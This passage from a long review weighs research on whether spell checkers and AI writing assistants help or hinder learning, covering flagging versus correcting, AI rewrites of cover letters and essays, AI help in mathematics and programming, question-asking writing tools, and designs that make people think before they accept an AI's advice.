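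Blázquez-Carretero then ran 60 other compositions through the prototype and through Word. On average, the prototype detected 92.5% of the errors in a composition, compared with 83.2% for Word. The two gave suitable feedback at similar rates, 71.8% and 72.9%. Word sometimes offered only wrong alternatives. For "attendo", which should have been *atiendo* ("I'm paying attention"), Word's first suggestion was a word meaning "I'm lacing". The prototype instead showed an explanation that Spanish has no double t. When it had no explanation for an error, it showed a message telling the learner to consult a dictionary.

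This test measured the software's accuracy, not whether anyone learned to spell. The prototype makes learners rewrite the word themselves instead of clicking on a replacement. If the summer students in the earlier experiment used a version that worked the same way, typing the correction may account for some of their improvement. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore compared complete tools, so their results can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of typing. An experiment could separate them by giving everyone the same menu and varying only whether it contained a rule and whether people had to type the correction.

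### Marking an error without correcting it

Neither Fleming nor Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested a tool that only flags errors. The best evidence on flags comes from a 2017 study by Lin, Liu and Paas, which Blázquez-Carretero and Woore summarise. The researchers had 88 Taiwanese university students proofread an English text with 23 common misspellings, and randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. One group saw a red line under each error, a second had the red lines and a computer dictionary, a third had the red lines and a menu of possible spellings, and the fourth had no help.

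On a test straight afterwards, all three groups that had seen the red lines were better than the group without help at finding and correcting misspellings in similar passages. A day later, all three were still better at finding the errors, but only the students who had used the menu or the dictionary were still better at correcting them.

This is roughly what memory research predicts for words that people do not know. It also shows the risk of testing too soon, because the flags looked effective for both skills on the first day. The result does not mean that flags did nothing for correction, since the comparison was with students who had no help, not directly with those who had the menu. The students were also learning English, and a native speaker who sees a line under "occassion" is more likely to find the extra letter.

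Looking a word up in a dictionary takes more effort than choosing it from a menu, but the dictionary and menu groups both still had their advantage in correction a day later. The experiment therefore supports asking writers to make an effort that ends in an answer, though it gives no strong reason to make them leave the document to find it.

#### What language teachers have found

Second-language teachers can mark an essay with direct feedback, which gives the answer, or indirect feedback, which only marks the error. Kang and Han (2015), in *The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy*, pooled 21 studies of whether written correction improves students' grammar. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore report the average effect sizes as 0.60 for direct feedback and 0.36 for indirect feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both kinds seem to help,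 and the evidence favours giving the answer, though not conclusively.

*The Interaction Between Grammatical Knowledge and Explicitness in L2 Written Corrective Feedback* (Brown) notes that several researchers, teachers and students favour indirect feedback, even though recent evidence points to benefits from direct feedback for grammar over time. Part of that evidence comes from *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken, 2012), which studied both kinds of feedback with 268 learners. Unlike studies that target one rule at a time, it examined correction of every type of error, which is closer to what a spell checker or grammar checker does.

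The linguist John Truscott has argued for decades that teachers should not correct errors in students' writing. In *The effectiveness of error correction*, a critique of the meta-analyses, he concludes that correction is not effective. *The effect of direct and indirect corrective feedback* (2008) reports that he also considers it harmful because it takes time and energy away from more useful parts of writing lessons. In *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in second language writing*, Van Beuningen looked for harmful side effects as well as benefits and concluded instead that comprehensive correction is a valuable teaching tool.

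Truscott's objection has less force against spelling software. Marking errors takes time that a teacher could spend planning lessons, but a spell checker takes up none of the teacher's time, and the Spanish learners wrote about as quickly with it as without it. The 2012 study notes that Truscott has also allowed that correction may have some value for errors that are not grammatical. A student can memorise the correct spelling of a word, but knowing when to use the past tense requires a system of rules, and correcting one verb may teach very little of it. Because of this difference, averages from grammar research are an unreliable guide to whether it is better to flag a misspelling or supply the correct spelling.

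Shintani and Aubrey (2016), in a rare comparison described by Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, had teachers correct one grammatical structure in language students' writing, either while the students worked in a shared online document or after they had finished. Both groups improved more than students who got no feedback, but those corrected as they wrote had larger and longer-lasting gains. This is some evidence against saving corrections for the end of a document, although a live teacher can adapt to each student and an underline can't.

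### The results side by side

The table lists the main experiments by kind of correction. Numbers in different columns can't be compared, because the tests measured different things. A dash means the experiment did not include that treatment.

| Kind of correction | English words, same session (Fleming, fifth experiment): correct words relative to no help | Spanish patterns, three days later (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore): improvement in effect sizes | English misspellings, one day later (Lin, Liu and Paas): advantage over no help |
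|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | 2.94 | 0.32, not significant | – |
| Autocorrect with a lasting highlight | 2.84 | – | – |
| Visible correction, chosen from a menu | 2.81 | 0.70 | Finding and correcting |
| Visible correction, whole word retyped | 3.38 | – | – |
| Visible correction, misspelling repaired by hand | 3.77 | – | – |
| Visible correction with a rule | – | 1.01 to 1.12 | – |
| Flag only | – | – | Finding only |
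| Flag and a dictionary | – | – | Finding and correcting |
| Full withholding | 1 (baseline) | 0.23 to 0.36, not significant | Baseline |
| Correct text to copy | 2.34 | – | – |

Writers learned least when correction was fully withheld, wherever researchers tested it. Visible correction does well in every column, and best when the writer also has to type the word or gets a rule. Flags fall in between. Silent correction is harder to rank because it matched the menu in one experiment and did worse in another.

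None of these experiments tested a spell checker that makes writers try again before it shows the answer, so the table has no row for delayed correction. Fleming's repair tool required the most similar effort, but its users could see the right spelling the whole time, so they practised typing a word correctly without having to recall it.

A small Malaysian study seems to contradict the good results for visible correction. In *The Influence of Spell-Checkers on Students’ Ability to Generate Repairs*, Rimbar (2017) gave 30 pupils in their first year of secondary school a dictation containing 35 commonly misspelled words. Fourteen pupils wrote it by hand, typed it with a spell checker and then wrote it by hand again. The other 16 wrote it by hand twice. The spell-checker group's average rose from 22.9 correct words to 25.2, and the other group's from 24.2 to 24.5. Neither the spell-checker group's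 improvement nor the final difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Rimbar concludes that pupils do not absorb the corrections.

Only 14 pupils used the tool, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Their average rose by about two words more than the other group's, but they had also written the dictation one extra time. Their score while they had the spell checker, only 28.3 out of 35, is more informative. One pupil typed "emajin" for "imagine", and the menu offered "remain", "email" and "main". Another ended up with "One open time" instead of "once upon a time", and nothing was underlined.

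In Fleming's first experiment, too, participants learned fewer words from the tool that supplied fewer correct ones. This may explain part of the Spanish result, since Word's users could not learn from a menu that lacked the right answer. Much of the apparent difference between kinds of correction could reflect how often the software identified the intended word. Leaving some of the work to the writer makes sense only if the tool corrects well, because the effort is wasted when it often guesses wrong.

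### What a later test might change

Most of these tests came too soon after practice to show what people retain. Fleming's participants took the last test in the same session as the practice, so they could have remembered "occasion" from a few minutes earlier, whichever tool had shown it to them. According to the theory of desirable difficulties, such a test makes easy methods look more effective than they are. On a later test, the scores for autocorrect and the menu might therefore no longer be nearly equal, and the people who repaired their own errors could be further ahead.

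Blázquez-Carretero and Woore planned a second test a week after the first, but only 56 of the original 107 learners took it, and the dropouts were not a random sample. In the group without a spell checker, the learners who left had made an average of 13.0 errors at the start, compared with 8.1 among those who stayed. Those who stayed were therefore better spellers, on average, than the original group, so the researchers left the later test out of their analysis. Their main result still covers a longer gap than Fleming's, because the learners had a weekend between the last exercise and the first test.

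Testing writers later would not necessarily favour the tools that withhold more. In the Taiwanese experiment, students who saw only flags lost their advantage in correction by the next day, while those who had seen the answers kept it. The Luganda vocabulary experiment had a similar result. For words that people do not know, a later test seems more likely to increase the advantage of having seen the answer.

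If withholding the answer for a few seconds ever teaches people more than showing it at once, it should do so with words they half know, because they have a fair chance of getting those right on another try. This question is still open because none of these experiments separated such words from the ones people had never learned. Researchers could do so by giving adults a dictation and then a second try at each misspelled word, without showing the answer. Words that a person fixed on the second try would count as half known. The researchers could then randomly assign each person's remaining practice to a flag, a menu or a delayed answer, and test the same words a month later.

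## Do the same lessons hold for AI that rewrites whole sentences?

"Accommodate" has one correct spelling, so a tool can show it, hide it or wait before giving it. Sentences are less clear-cut. Suppose someone writes, "Due to the fact that the hall can only accommodate ninety guests, it is requested that replies be sent by Friday." A chatbot might return "The hall seats ninety, so please reply by Friday." The original has no errors, and a good editor could have improved it in many other ways.

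The chatbot has cut a wordy opening, swapped a long verb for a short one and addressed the reader directly. Because it made these changes all at once, the writer may not notice which helped most. But the writer can imitate the new sentence's concise style in an email about something else, whereas seeing "accommodate" spelled correctly mostly helps with spelling that one word.

Withholding help also means something different when a tool can rewrite whole sentences. The tool could mark a sentence as wordy and leave the rewriting to the writer, much like a flag-only spell checker. It could prompt the writer to say what the reader needs to know, or show its own version only after the writer has attempted a second draft of the sentence. If the writer also asks for an argument, such as three reasons to book a bigger hall, the tool may supply the reasoning as well as the wording.

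### Practising cover letters with an AI editor

People can learn from AI rewrites, at least for a day. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments in which adults learned to improve cover letters. In the first, 2,238 people spent two minutes editing a bad letter and then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". One group practised on a new letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it using those principles. A second group practised without the tool, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

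The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (effect size 0.38), though they had used about a quarter as many keystrokes and slightly less time while practising. A day later their advantage was just as large (0.41), while people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. Lira and colleagues asked 150 outsiders to predict the result, and most expected people to learn more by practising alone.

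Another experiment, with 2,003 people, tested whether people needed to use the tool or only see its output. One group only read an AI-rewritten letter and couldn't edit it. They improved as much as the people who practised with the tool, and more than those who practised alone (0.37). The advantage over practising alone remained a day later among the 633 people who responded to a follow-up invitation. Reading the example took about three minutes less than practising alone.

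This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn only when they struggle. It fits better with the spelling experiments, in which people learned little from practice unless they saw the correct spelling. The people who practised alone on cover letters got one AI-generated suggestion afterwards but never saw a good version of the letter. Lira and colleagues therefore compared seeing an example with not seeing one, and did not test whether people learn more if they see the example only after trying for themselves. Everyone had also already tried to fix one bad letter and read the lesson, so they knew what to look for in the example.

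The benefit looks smaller in readers' choices than in the letters' scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how well each letter followed the five principles, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. But when other readers chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, they picked those from the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. Some of the measured learning may have been in following these particular principles, with little effect on how readers respond.

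The same problem affects the most striking comparison, which is with human editors. In an experiment, 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone and improved it the next day with the AI tool, a professional editor's comments and rewrite, or Google Search. On the final unaided test, the AI group scored higher than the editor group (0.20) and the Google group (0.46). The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience, but their rewrites followed the five principles less closely than the tool's did. Readers choosing whom to interview had no preference between the AI group and the editor group, though it would still be impressive for a cheap tool to teach about as well as an experienced editor.

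### Essays written with a chatbot

An ordinary chatbot gives people more freedom than the cover-letter tool, so they can use it without learning anything. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In some rooms, chosen at random, students could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on their screens. In the other rooms, they could use only traditional resources such as search engines and the library. About a week later, everyone took another test and wrote another essay on the same topic without help.

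On the first test, where AI was banned, students who had studied with access to it got 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still five percentage points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. Students in the AI rooms broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the original lead.

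These tests measured knowledge of the topic, so the essays are better evidence about writing. At first, students with AI wrote slightly better essays than the others, but the difference was not significant. A week later, without AI, their essays were clearer and better written (0.30) and more relevant to the question (0.26). Ratings of accuracy, evidence, organisation and overall quality did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the students became better writers is suggestive at most.

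One likely reason for the gains is that AI changed how students spent their time. Students with access to it spent 12% less time on writing activities and 10% more on reading and searching for information, but about the same time in total. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory might spend the time they save on something else entirely.

The average also combines two different ways of using the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes used the ChatGPT logs to classify 49% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The students who had AI do the work handed in much better essays than the students without AI (0.54), but that advantage had disappeared a week later (0.02). The students who asked for explanations handed in essays that were barely better at first (0.05) and were somewhat ahead a week later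 (0.22), although this last difference could be due to chance.

Students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted to learn may have been more likely to ask for explanations, so these results don't establish that delegating the essay prevented students from learning. The groups were also small. If about half the students were in the AI rooms, only about two dozen delegated the essay. Even those students did somewhat better on the later knowledge test than students without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

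Other experiments with essays and studying have been less encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes two of them. In a 2025 experiment, Yizhou Fan, a different researcher, and colleagues gave some of 117 participants access to ChatGPT. Those participants' essays improved, but they did not learn detectably more about the subject or become better at applying it elsewhere. In the other experiment, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who studied in the traditional way. Very few of these experiments tested people after such a long delay.

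#### Language learners over several months

Most people use writing tools for years, so a single session is a poor substitute for ordinary use. *A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students of English in Japan for a semester. The students wrote five first drafts in class without help. One class then revised each draft alone with a checklist, while the other asked ChatGPT for feedback based on the same checklist. Thomas and Huntley compared only the first drafts, so that the scores would reflect what the students could do themselves.

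Both classes improved between the first and fourth essays, and their overall scores did not differ significantly. By the fourth essay, however, the ChatGPT class had become more accurate than the other, making about 10 grammar and word-choice errors per 100 words compared with about 14. The ChatGPT students may have learned from the corrections, but they also spent 45 minutes reading English before each class, while the other students did their reading afterwards.

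On the fifth essay, the ChatGPT class made more errors than the other class, about 20 per 100 words compared with 18. Thomas and Huntley left this essay out of their statistical tests because its topic seemed harder, but an advantage that disappears when the topic changes is probably not a lasting improvement in grammar. The students also revised at home, so nobody knows how carefully the ChatGPT class read the feedback or whether the other class used ChatGPT too.

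In *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planned to randomly assign learners of English to basic correction, as in Grammarly, or to a chatbot like ChatGPT, and have them write an essay every month for six months. That experiment would have been especially useful for this question, but in the version they ran, everyone had Microsoft's Editor, and one group also had Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and monthly emails encouraging them to use it.

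The later results do not show which tool is better. Li and colleagues recruited 24 international students who had just arrived in the United States, and 15 completed the final survey. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they used either kind of tool, so the experiment could not compare the tools' effects. Both groups could also use other AI in their daily lives. Li and colleagues conclude, among other lessons, that it is extremely hard to control which tools people use.

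Across the whole sample, how often students used AI had no significant relationship with their vocabulary or essay scores, but those who said they analysed its suggestions scored higher than those who said they skimmed and accepted them. Because the sample was small and students rated their own habits, it's unclear whether careful reading caused the higher scores. Stronger students may find suggestions easier to analyse. The students' essays improved in ideas and fluency over the six months, but not in accuracy, which automatic correction deals with most directly.

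### Mathematics and programming

The clearest evidence of harm comes from mathematics rather than writing. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey for their paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. According to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, a second group used a version developed with input from teachers, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third used traditional resources.

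Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised on their own, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that their exam scores only matched those of the students who practised on their own.

The hints largely avoided the harm, but there is no sign that they taught students more than ordinary practice did. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the chatbots came from withholding answers, since the second one also included help from teachers. The practice scores would have been a very poor guide to how much students learned from either tool.

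Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The AI users did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code.

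Some developers in the AI group did well on the quiz. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers that discusses this experiment, notes that the lowest scores were among those who delegated the work to the AI. Fan adds that developers who stayed more engaged with the task learned more, but like the Middlebury students, they chose how they worked. Access to AI was assigned at random, so the experiment shows that access reduced learning on average, but not that a particular way of using AI caused the reduction.

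*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing when people should see the answer. In it, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant for some of the problems and could get a solution just by typing "answer?", while the others had no assistant. Anyone in either group who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution.

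The people without AI therefore had delayed correction, while those with AI could see the answer before trying. After losing the assistant, the people who had used it solved fewer problems and were less persistent. Fan reports an average effect of about −0.42 across this and related trials, which had 1,222 participants, with the harm concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Lower motivation may explain part of the drop, because working alone can feel tedious just after losing an assistant. The result is still some of the best evidence for making people try before they see an answer.

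Making help slightly harder to get may change how often people ask for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) made AI help with logic puzzles easier or harder to get, and people asked more often when it was easier. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who worked harder at solving puzzles on their own improved more. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so these last two findings are weaker than the first.

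### Tools that ask questions

Several research groups have built writing tools that leave the rewriting to the writer. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes one for argumentative essays that stays silent while the writer drafts. When the writer asks for feedback, a language model identifies the essay's claims and the reasons given for them, and checks whether each reason supports its claim.

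One version of the program then underlines weak reasoning in red and explains the problem. In the other version, a chatbot asks about one weak link at a time. For example, if an essay argues for a bigger hall because last year's party was popular, the chatbot might ask how the party's popularity shows that the hall was too small. The chatbot is instructed not to reveal the problem. The program adds a note to the essay as a reminder to fix the flaw only after the writer has put it into words.

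This isolates the effect of withholding better than most tests, since both versions find the same flaws and differ mainly in whether they reveal them. But Hugenroth and colleagues have tried it on only seven people, three with the red underlines and four with the chatbot, and asked them about the experience without testing what they had learned. One person liked having to think independently. Another complained that the chatbot had asked something the essay answered in its next few sentences. In a separate test, the language model was right 87% of the time about whether one short statement followed from another. A writer can easily dismiss a mistaken underline, but might spend several minutes looking for a nonexistent flaw if a chatbot keeps asking about it.

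*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes Writor, a tool based on university writing centres, where students discuss drafts with a tutor. Many American centres began in the 1940s by cleaning up students' papers. About forty years later, they shifted their focus to improving the writer, and tutors learned to ask questions and describe a reader's reaction without supplying corrections. Writor helps the writer set goals, praises what works and discusses problems, but avoids producing text the writer could paste into the draft.

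Liu and colleagues interviewed ten tutors to help design Writor, then asked 30 writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers to review it. The reviewers thought its approach to feedback was at least as good as that of commercial chatbots, but not as deep as human teaching. Those who were sceptical of AI in writing liked it most. These opinions are informed, but no students used Writor in the review, so it doesn't show whether anyone would learn from it or keep using it.

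A third tool, VISAR, has been used in real classrooms, in a study that came closer to measuring learning. Students arrange their claims and evidence on a map, and the software suggests evidence, counterarguments and possible weaknesses. It can also write a draft, which is deliberately rough so that students have to revise it. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49 undergraduates used VISAR for a week to improve essays they had already drafted.

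Most of the data measure engagement. Editing the map made up 71% of the recorded actions, and requests for a new draft only 6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that students naturally choose features that make them think when these are available. That seems too strong, because an instructor had just demonstrated those features in class. The students might have behaved differently working alone close to a deadline.

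An expert graded a sample of 37 essays that students had written with VISAR's help. Students who more often asked for evidence and counterarguments made clearer claims, while those who more often regenerated drafts had weaker arguments. However, students with weak arguments may have asked for new drafts because they were stuck. The scores also don't measure how well students could write without VISAR.

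The only test of learning was an eight-question quiz on the principles of argument, such as where a rebuttal belongs. Fourteen students took it before and after using VISAR, and their average rose from 5.8 to 7.5. But they also had a lesson in between and answered the same questions both times. Without a comparison group, the improvement could have come from the lesson or the repetition rather than from VISAR. The quiz also didn't test whether students could write a good rebuttal, which is harder than knowing where one belongs.

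There is stronger evidence that questions alone can leave people stuck. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 329 students to different kinds of AI feedback. Students told what to change had almost three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect on it. Combining the two worked best. Revising isn't the same as learning, but students are unlikely to learn much from a question they ignore. Flag-only spell checkers have a similar problem, since they help most when the writer already half knows the answer.

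AI feedback on a learner's own attempt can work well when it is more specific. In another trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. They did the communicating themselves, but they also received feedback on how they were doing, which a tool that only asks questions may never give.

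### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

The table shows the main experiments that ended in an unaided test. Most differed in the kind of help they tested and what they compared it with, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | What the comparison group had | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters (Lira and colleagues) | A full rewrite | Practice without a model letter | Better a day later |
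| Essays on a new topic (Contractor and Reyes) | Anything the student asked for | Web and library | More knowledge a week later, slightly better essays |
| English essays over a semester (Thomas and Huntley) | Feedback on each draft | A checklist | About the same |
| School mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | Answers on request | Traditional resources | Worse |
| School mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | Hints | Traditional resources | About the same |
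| A new programming library (Shen and Tamkin) | Answers on request | Coding by hand | Worse |
| Fractions (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*) | Answers on request | An attempt, then the correct solution | Worse |

One difference is how much a finished answer shows about how to produce it. Lira and colleagues point out that a single good letter illustrates the principles of professional writing, while the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how to solve it. Somebody who reads "The hall seats ninety, so please reply by Friday" can see that it is short and ends with a clear request, but somebody who reads that 1/4 plus 1/3 is 7/12 may not know where the 12 came from. Spelling is even simpler than cover letters, because the correct spelling is all the writer needs to remember.

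If this is right, AI rewrites should be better at teaching concise phrasing, layout and grammar than at teaching people to build an argument. Readers can't tell from a polished argument which objections its author considered or why they left out a weaker reason. None of the writing experiments tested this directly. The Middlebury students answered questions about how ideas were connected, but their tests and essays covered the topic they had just studied and didn't measure whether they could argue about something new.

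The practice and feedback people would get without AI matter just as much. The cover-letter writers learned almost nothing from practising without a model, so the rewrite didn't have to teach them much to do better. In the fractions experiment, people without AI both attempted the problems and saw the correct solutions, and AI made things worse by letting people skip the attempt. A writer who turns off a chatbot and gets no feedback is more like the people who practised cover letters alone. A writer whose editor corrects every draft has more to lose by giving the draft to a chatbot first.

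How much people do for themselves probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because in most of these experiments the learners who let AI do the work had chosen to do so. Lira and colleagues randomly assigned some people to do nothing but read a cover letter, and those people still learned. However, they had just had a lesson on what makes a letter good and had nothing else to do, so they had a reason to pay attention. An office worker who asks for a rewrite usually wants to send the email, and may paste it without reading it closely. Fan cites an analysis of about 575,000 student conversations with Claude, which found that in nearly half, students gave an instruction and took the result with minimal engagement.

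A tool could still provide rewrites but make people more likely to study them by asking for the writer's own version first, then showing its rewrite alongside with a short reason for each important change. The cover-letter writers in the experiment with human editors followed a similar order, drafting one day and revising with AI the next, and they learned at least as much as people who had a professional editor. Since everyone in that experiment drafted first, it can't show how much the drafting contributed. For a routine email, the extra step might take a minute, and some people would accept that if they could skip it when they were in a hurry.

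## Does holding back corrections make people less dependent on the tool?

Overreliance is a separate problem from weak spelling, since even a good speller may not notice when autocorrect changes "definately" to "defiantly". Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, offer a way to measure carefulness on its own. They had people make judgements about language with help from a fictional text-editing aid, and analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell right from wrong separately from how ready they are to say yes. They use the second quantity, called bias, to measure how readily people accept the aid's advice. Bias differed between groups that worked with different aids, so reliance depends partly on the tool.

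### How many errors get through

A calculation shows when overreliance does damage. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors in a month. If the tool misses a share *m* of them, and the writer finds a share *d* of those, the number left is 100 × *m* × (1 − *d*). Without a tool, a writer who finds 70% of errors would leave 30. The table shows how many errors remain with a tool if the writer checks as carefully as before, less carefully, or not at all.

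| Errors the tool misses | Left if the writer finds 70% of those | Left if the writer finds 40% | Left if the writer stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 42 | 70 |
| 20% | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The first row roughly describes the grammar checkers of twenty years ago. Word 2003 caught only six of the 20 most common kinds of grammar error, according to an analysis by Kies. Someone who trusted such a tool completely would have left 70 errors, more than twice as many as with no tool. With a tool that misses 5% of errors, the same person would leave only five.

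Carelessness therefore does less harm as tools improve, and beyond some point it is reasonable to check less. Good spellers need a more accurate tool to reach that point. Without a tool, a writer who finds 95% of their errors leaves 5 in every 100. If that writer stops checking and relies on a tool that misses 20%, four times as many errors remain. The tool has to miss fewer than 5% before relying on it alone leaves the writer with fewer errors.

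The calculation makes the tool look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the errors the tool misses tend to be real words, such as "form" for "from", which people also find hard to spot, so *d* is probably lower for them than for errors in general. Second, the tool can add errors. If it makes two bad replacements a month and the writer catches one, the other is a small share of the total in the first row but most of it in the last. As tools improve, spotting bad corrections may become more important than spotting missed errors.

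Withholding the right form also leaves some errors in the text. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors and the tool misses 20. If it only flags the other 80 and the writer can repair 90% of them, eight remain wrong. Even if the extra effort restored the share of missed errors that the writer catches from 40% to 70%, the writer would catch only six more. With a tool that misses 5%, an average of 9.5 flagged errors would remain wrong, and the writer would catch only 1.5 more of the missed ones. Delayed correction avoids most of this problem, since the writer gets the answer in the end.

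None of this applies when the writer doesn't have the tool. A writer who has stopped checking and doesn't start again when filling in a form by hand leaves all 100 errors in.

### Trust in spell checkers

People seem to check less when a spell checker is on. In a 2005 study, Dennis Galletta and colleagues had 65 students edit a business letter in Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker groups by their verbal scores on admissions tests.

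The checker helped both weaker and stronger students with the errors it flagged, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups followed its bad advice and made correct passages wrong. When the checker was off, the stronger students did much better than the weaker ones on the errors it doesn't flag. When it was on, they did no better than the weaker students and left about twice as many of these errors as strong students who worked without it. They presumably had the skill to find these errors, since similar students found them without the software. This is the clearest evidence that overreliance is a separate problem from weak spelling.

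Early results from 33 undergraduates made the harm look larger. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the stronger students averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker students averaged 12.3 and 17. Two of those averages exceed the 15 test items in the published study, so the early count must have covered more than those items.

The letter was also designed so that half of Word's flags were wrong and Word missed half of the real errors, which is much worse than most people experience. The experiment shows that people rely on a checker even when it performs badly, but it doesn't show that a typical document ends up with more errors. The students were also editing somebody else's letter, and may have cared less about it than about their own writing.

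*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, a 2017 study, had 64 college students correct a story with spelling errors and write their own story about a picture, with or without a spell checker. When they wrote their own story, the checker reduced spelling errors for everyone, but it did not reduce homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which".

That last result is weaker evidence of overreliance than it sounds. A checker that can't detect homophone errors won't reduce them. If the checker made people careless, homophone errors should have increased, but the study reports only that they did not fall.

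The study also compared good and poor spellers, using a separate spelling test. In the prepared story, the checker increased the share of errors corrected more for poor spellers than for good ones. But poor spellers more often said they put less effort into spelling when they had the checker. The researchers worry that poor spellers may treat it as their only proofreading. That is a real risk, though the evidence for it is self-reported.

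Flagging errors without correcting them prevents one kind of overreliance, because users can't accept a wrong suggestion like "defiantly" if the tool never offers it. But users can still take a missing underline as a sign that a word is correct. Galletta's stronger students made mistakes by trusting unmarked text, and a flag-only tool leaves just as much text unmarked as an ordinary spell checker.

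### Making people answer first

Researchers who study AI advice have tried to reduce overreliance with a method called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI tools in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

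In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. The first made them decide alone, then showed the suggestion and let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

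When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. Forcing also raised how often people found the right ingredient, from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. Forcing also didn't improve people's overall performance when the questions the AI got right were included.

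The first forcing design is the most like delayed spelling correction, because the person commits to an answer before seeing the machine's. It did not do significantly better than the other two designs. If the same were true for spelling, a short pause or a button might protect people about as well as a compulsory second try.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but wanted to use them about as much as the others (3.62 versus 3.78 out of 5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant). The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. That could mean that effective designs annoy people, or just that people who trust the AI follow its bad advice.

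On average, forcing helped people high in "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, only they chose the best overall replacement significantly more often with forcing. But people low in need for cognition improved almost as much at spotting the right ingredient, from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for those high in it. The benefits may therefore be more evenly spread than they first appear, at least for the easier part of a task.

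#### Later tests

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In another experiment the review describes, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the full solution reduced that reliance further. This counts against the idea that holding more back always makes people more careful.

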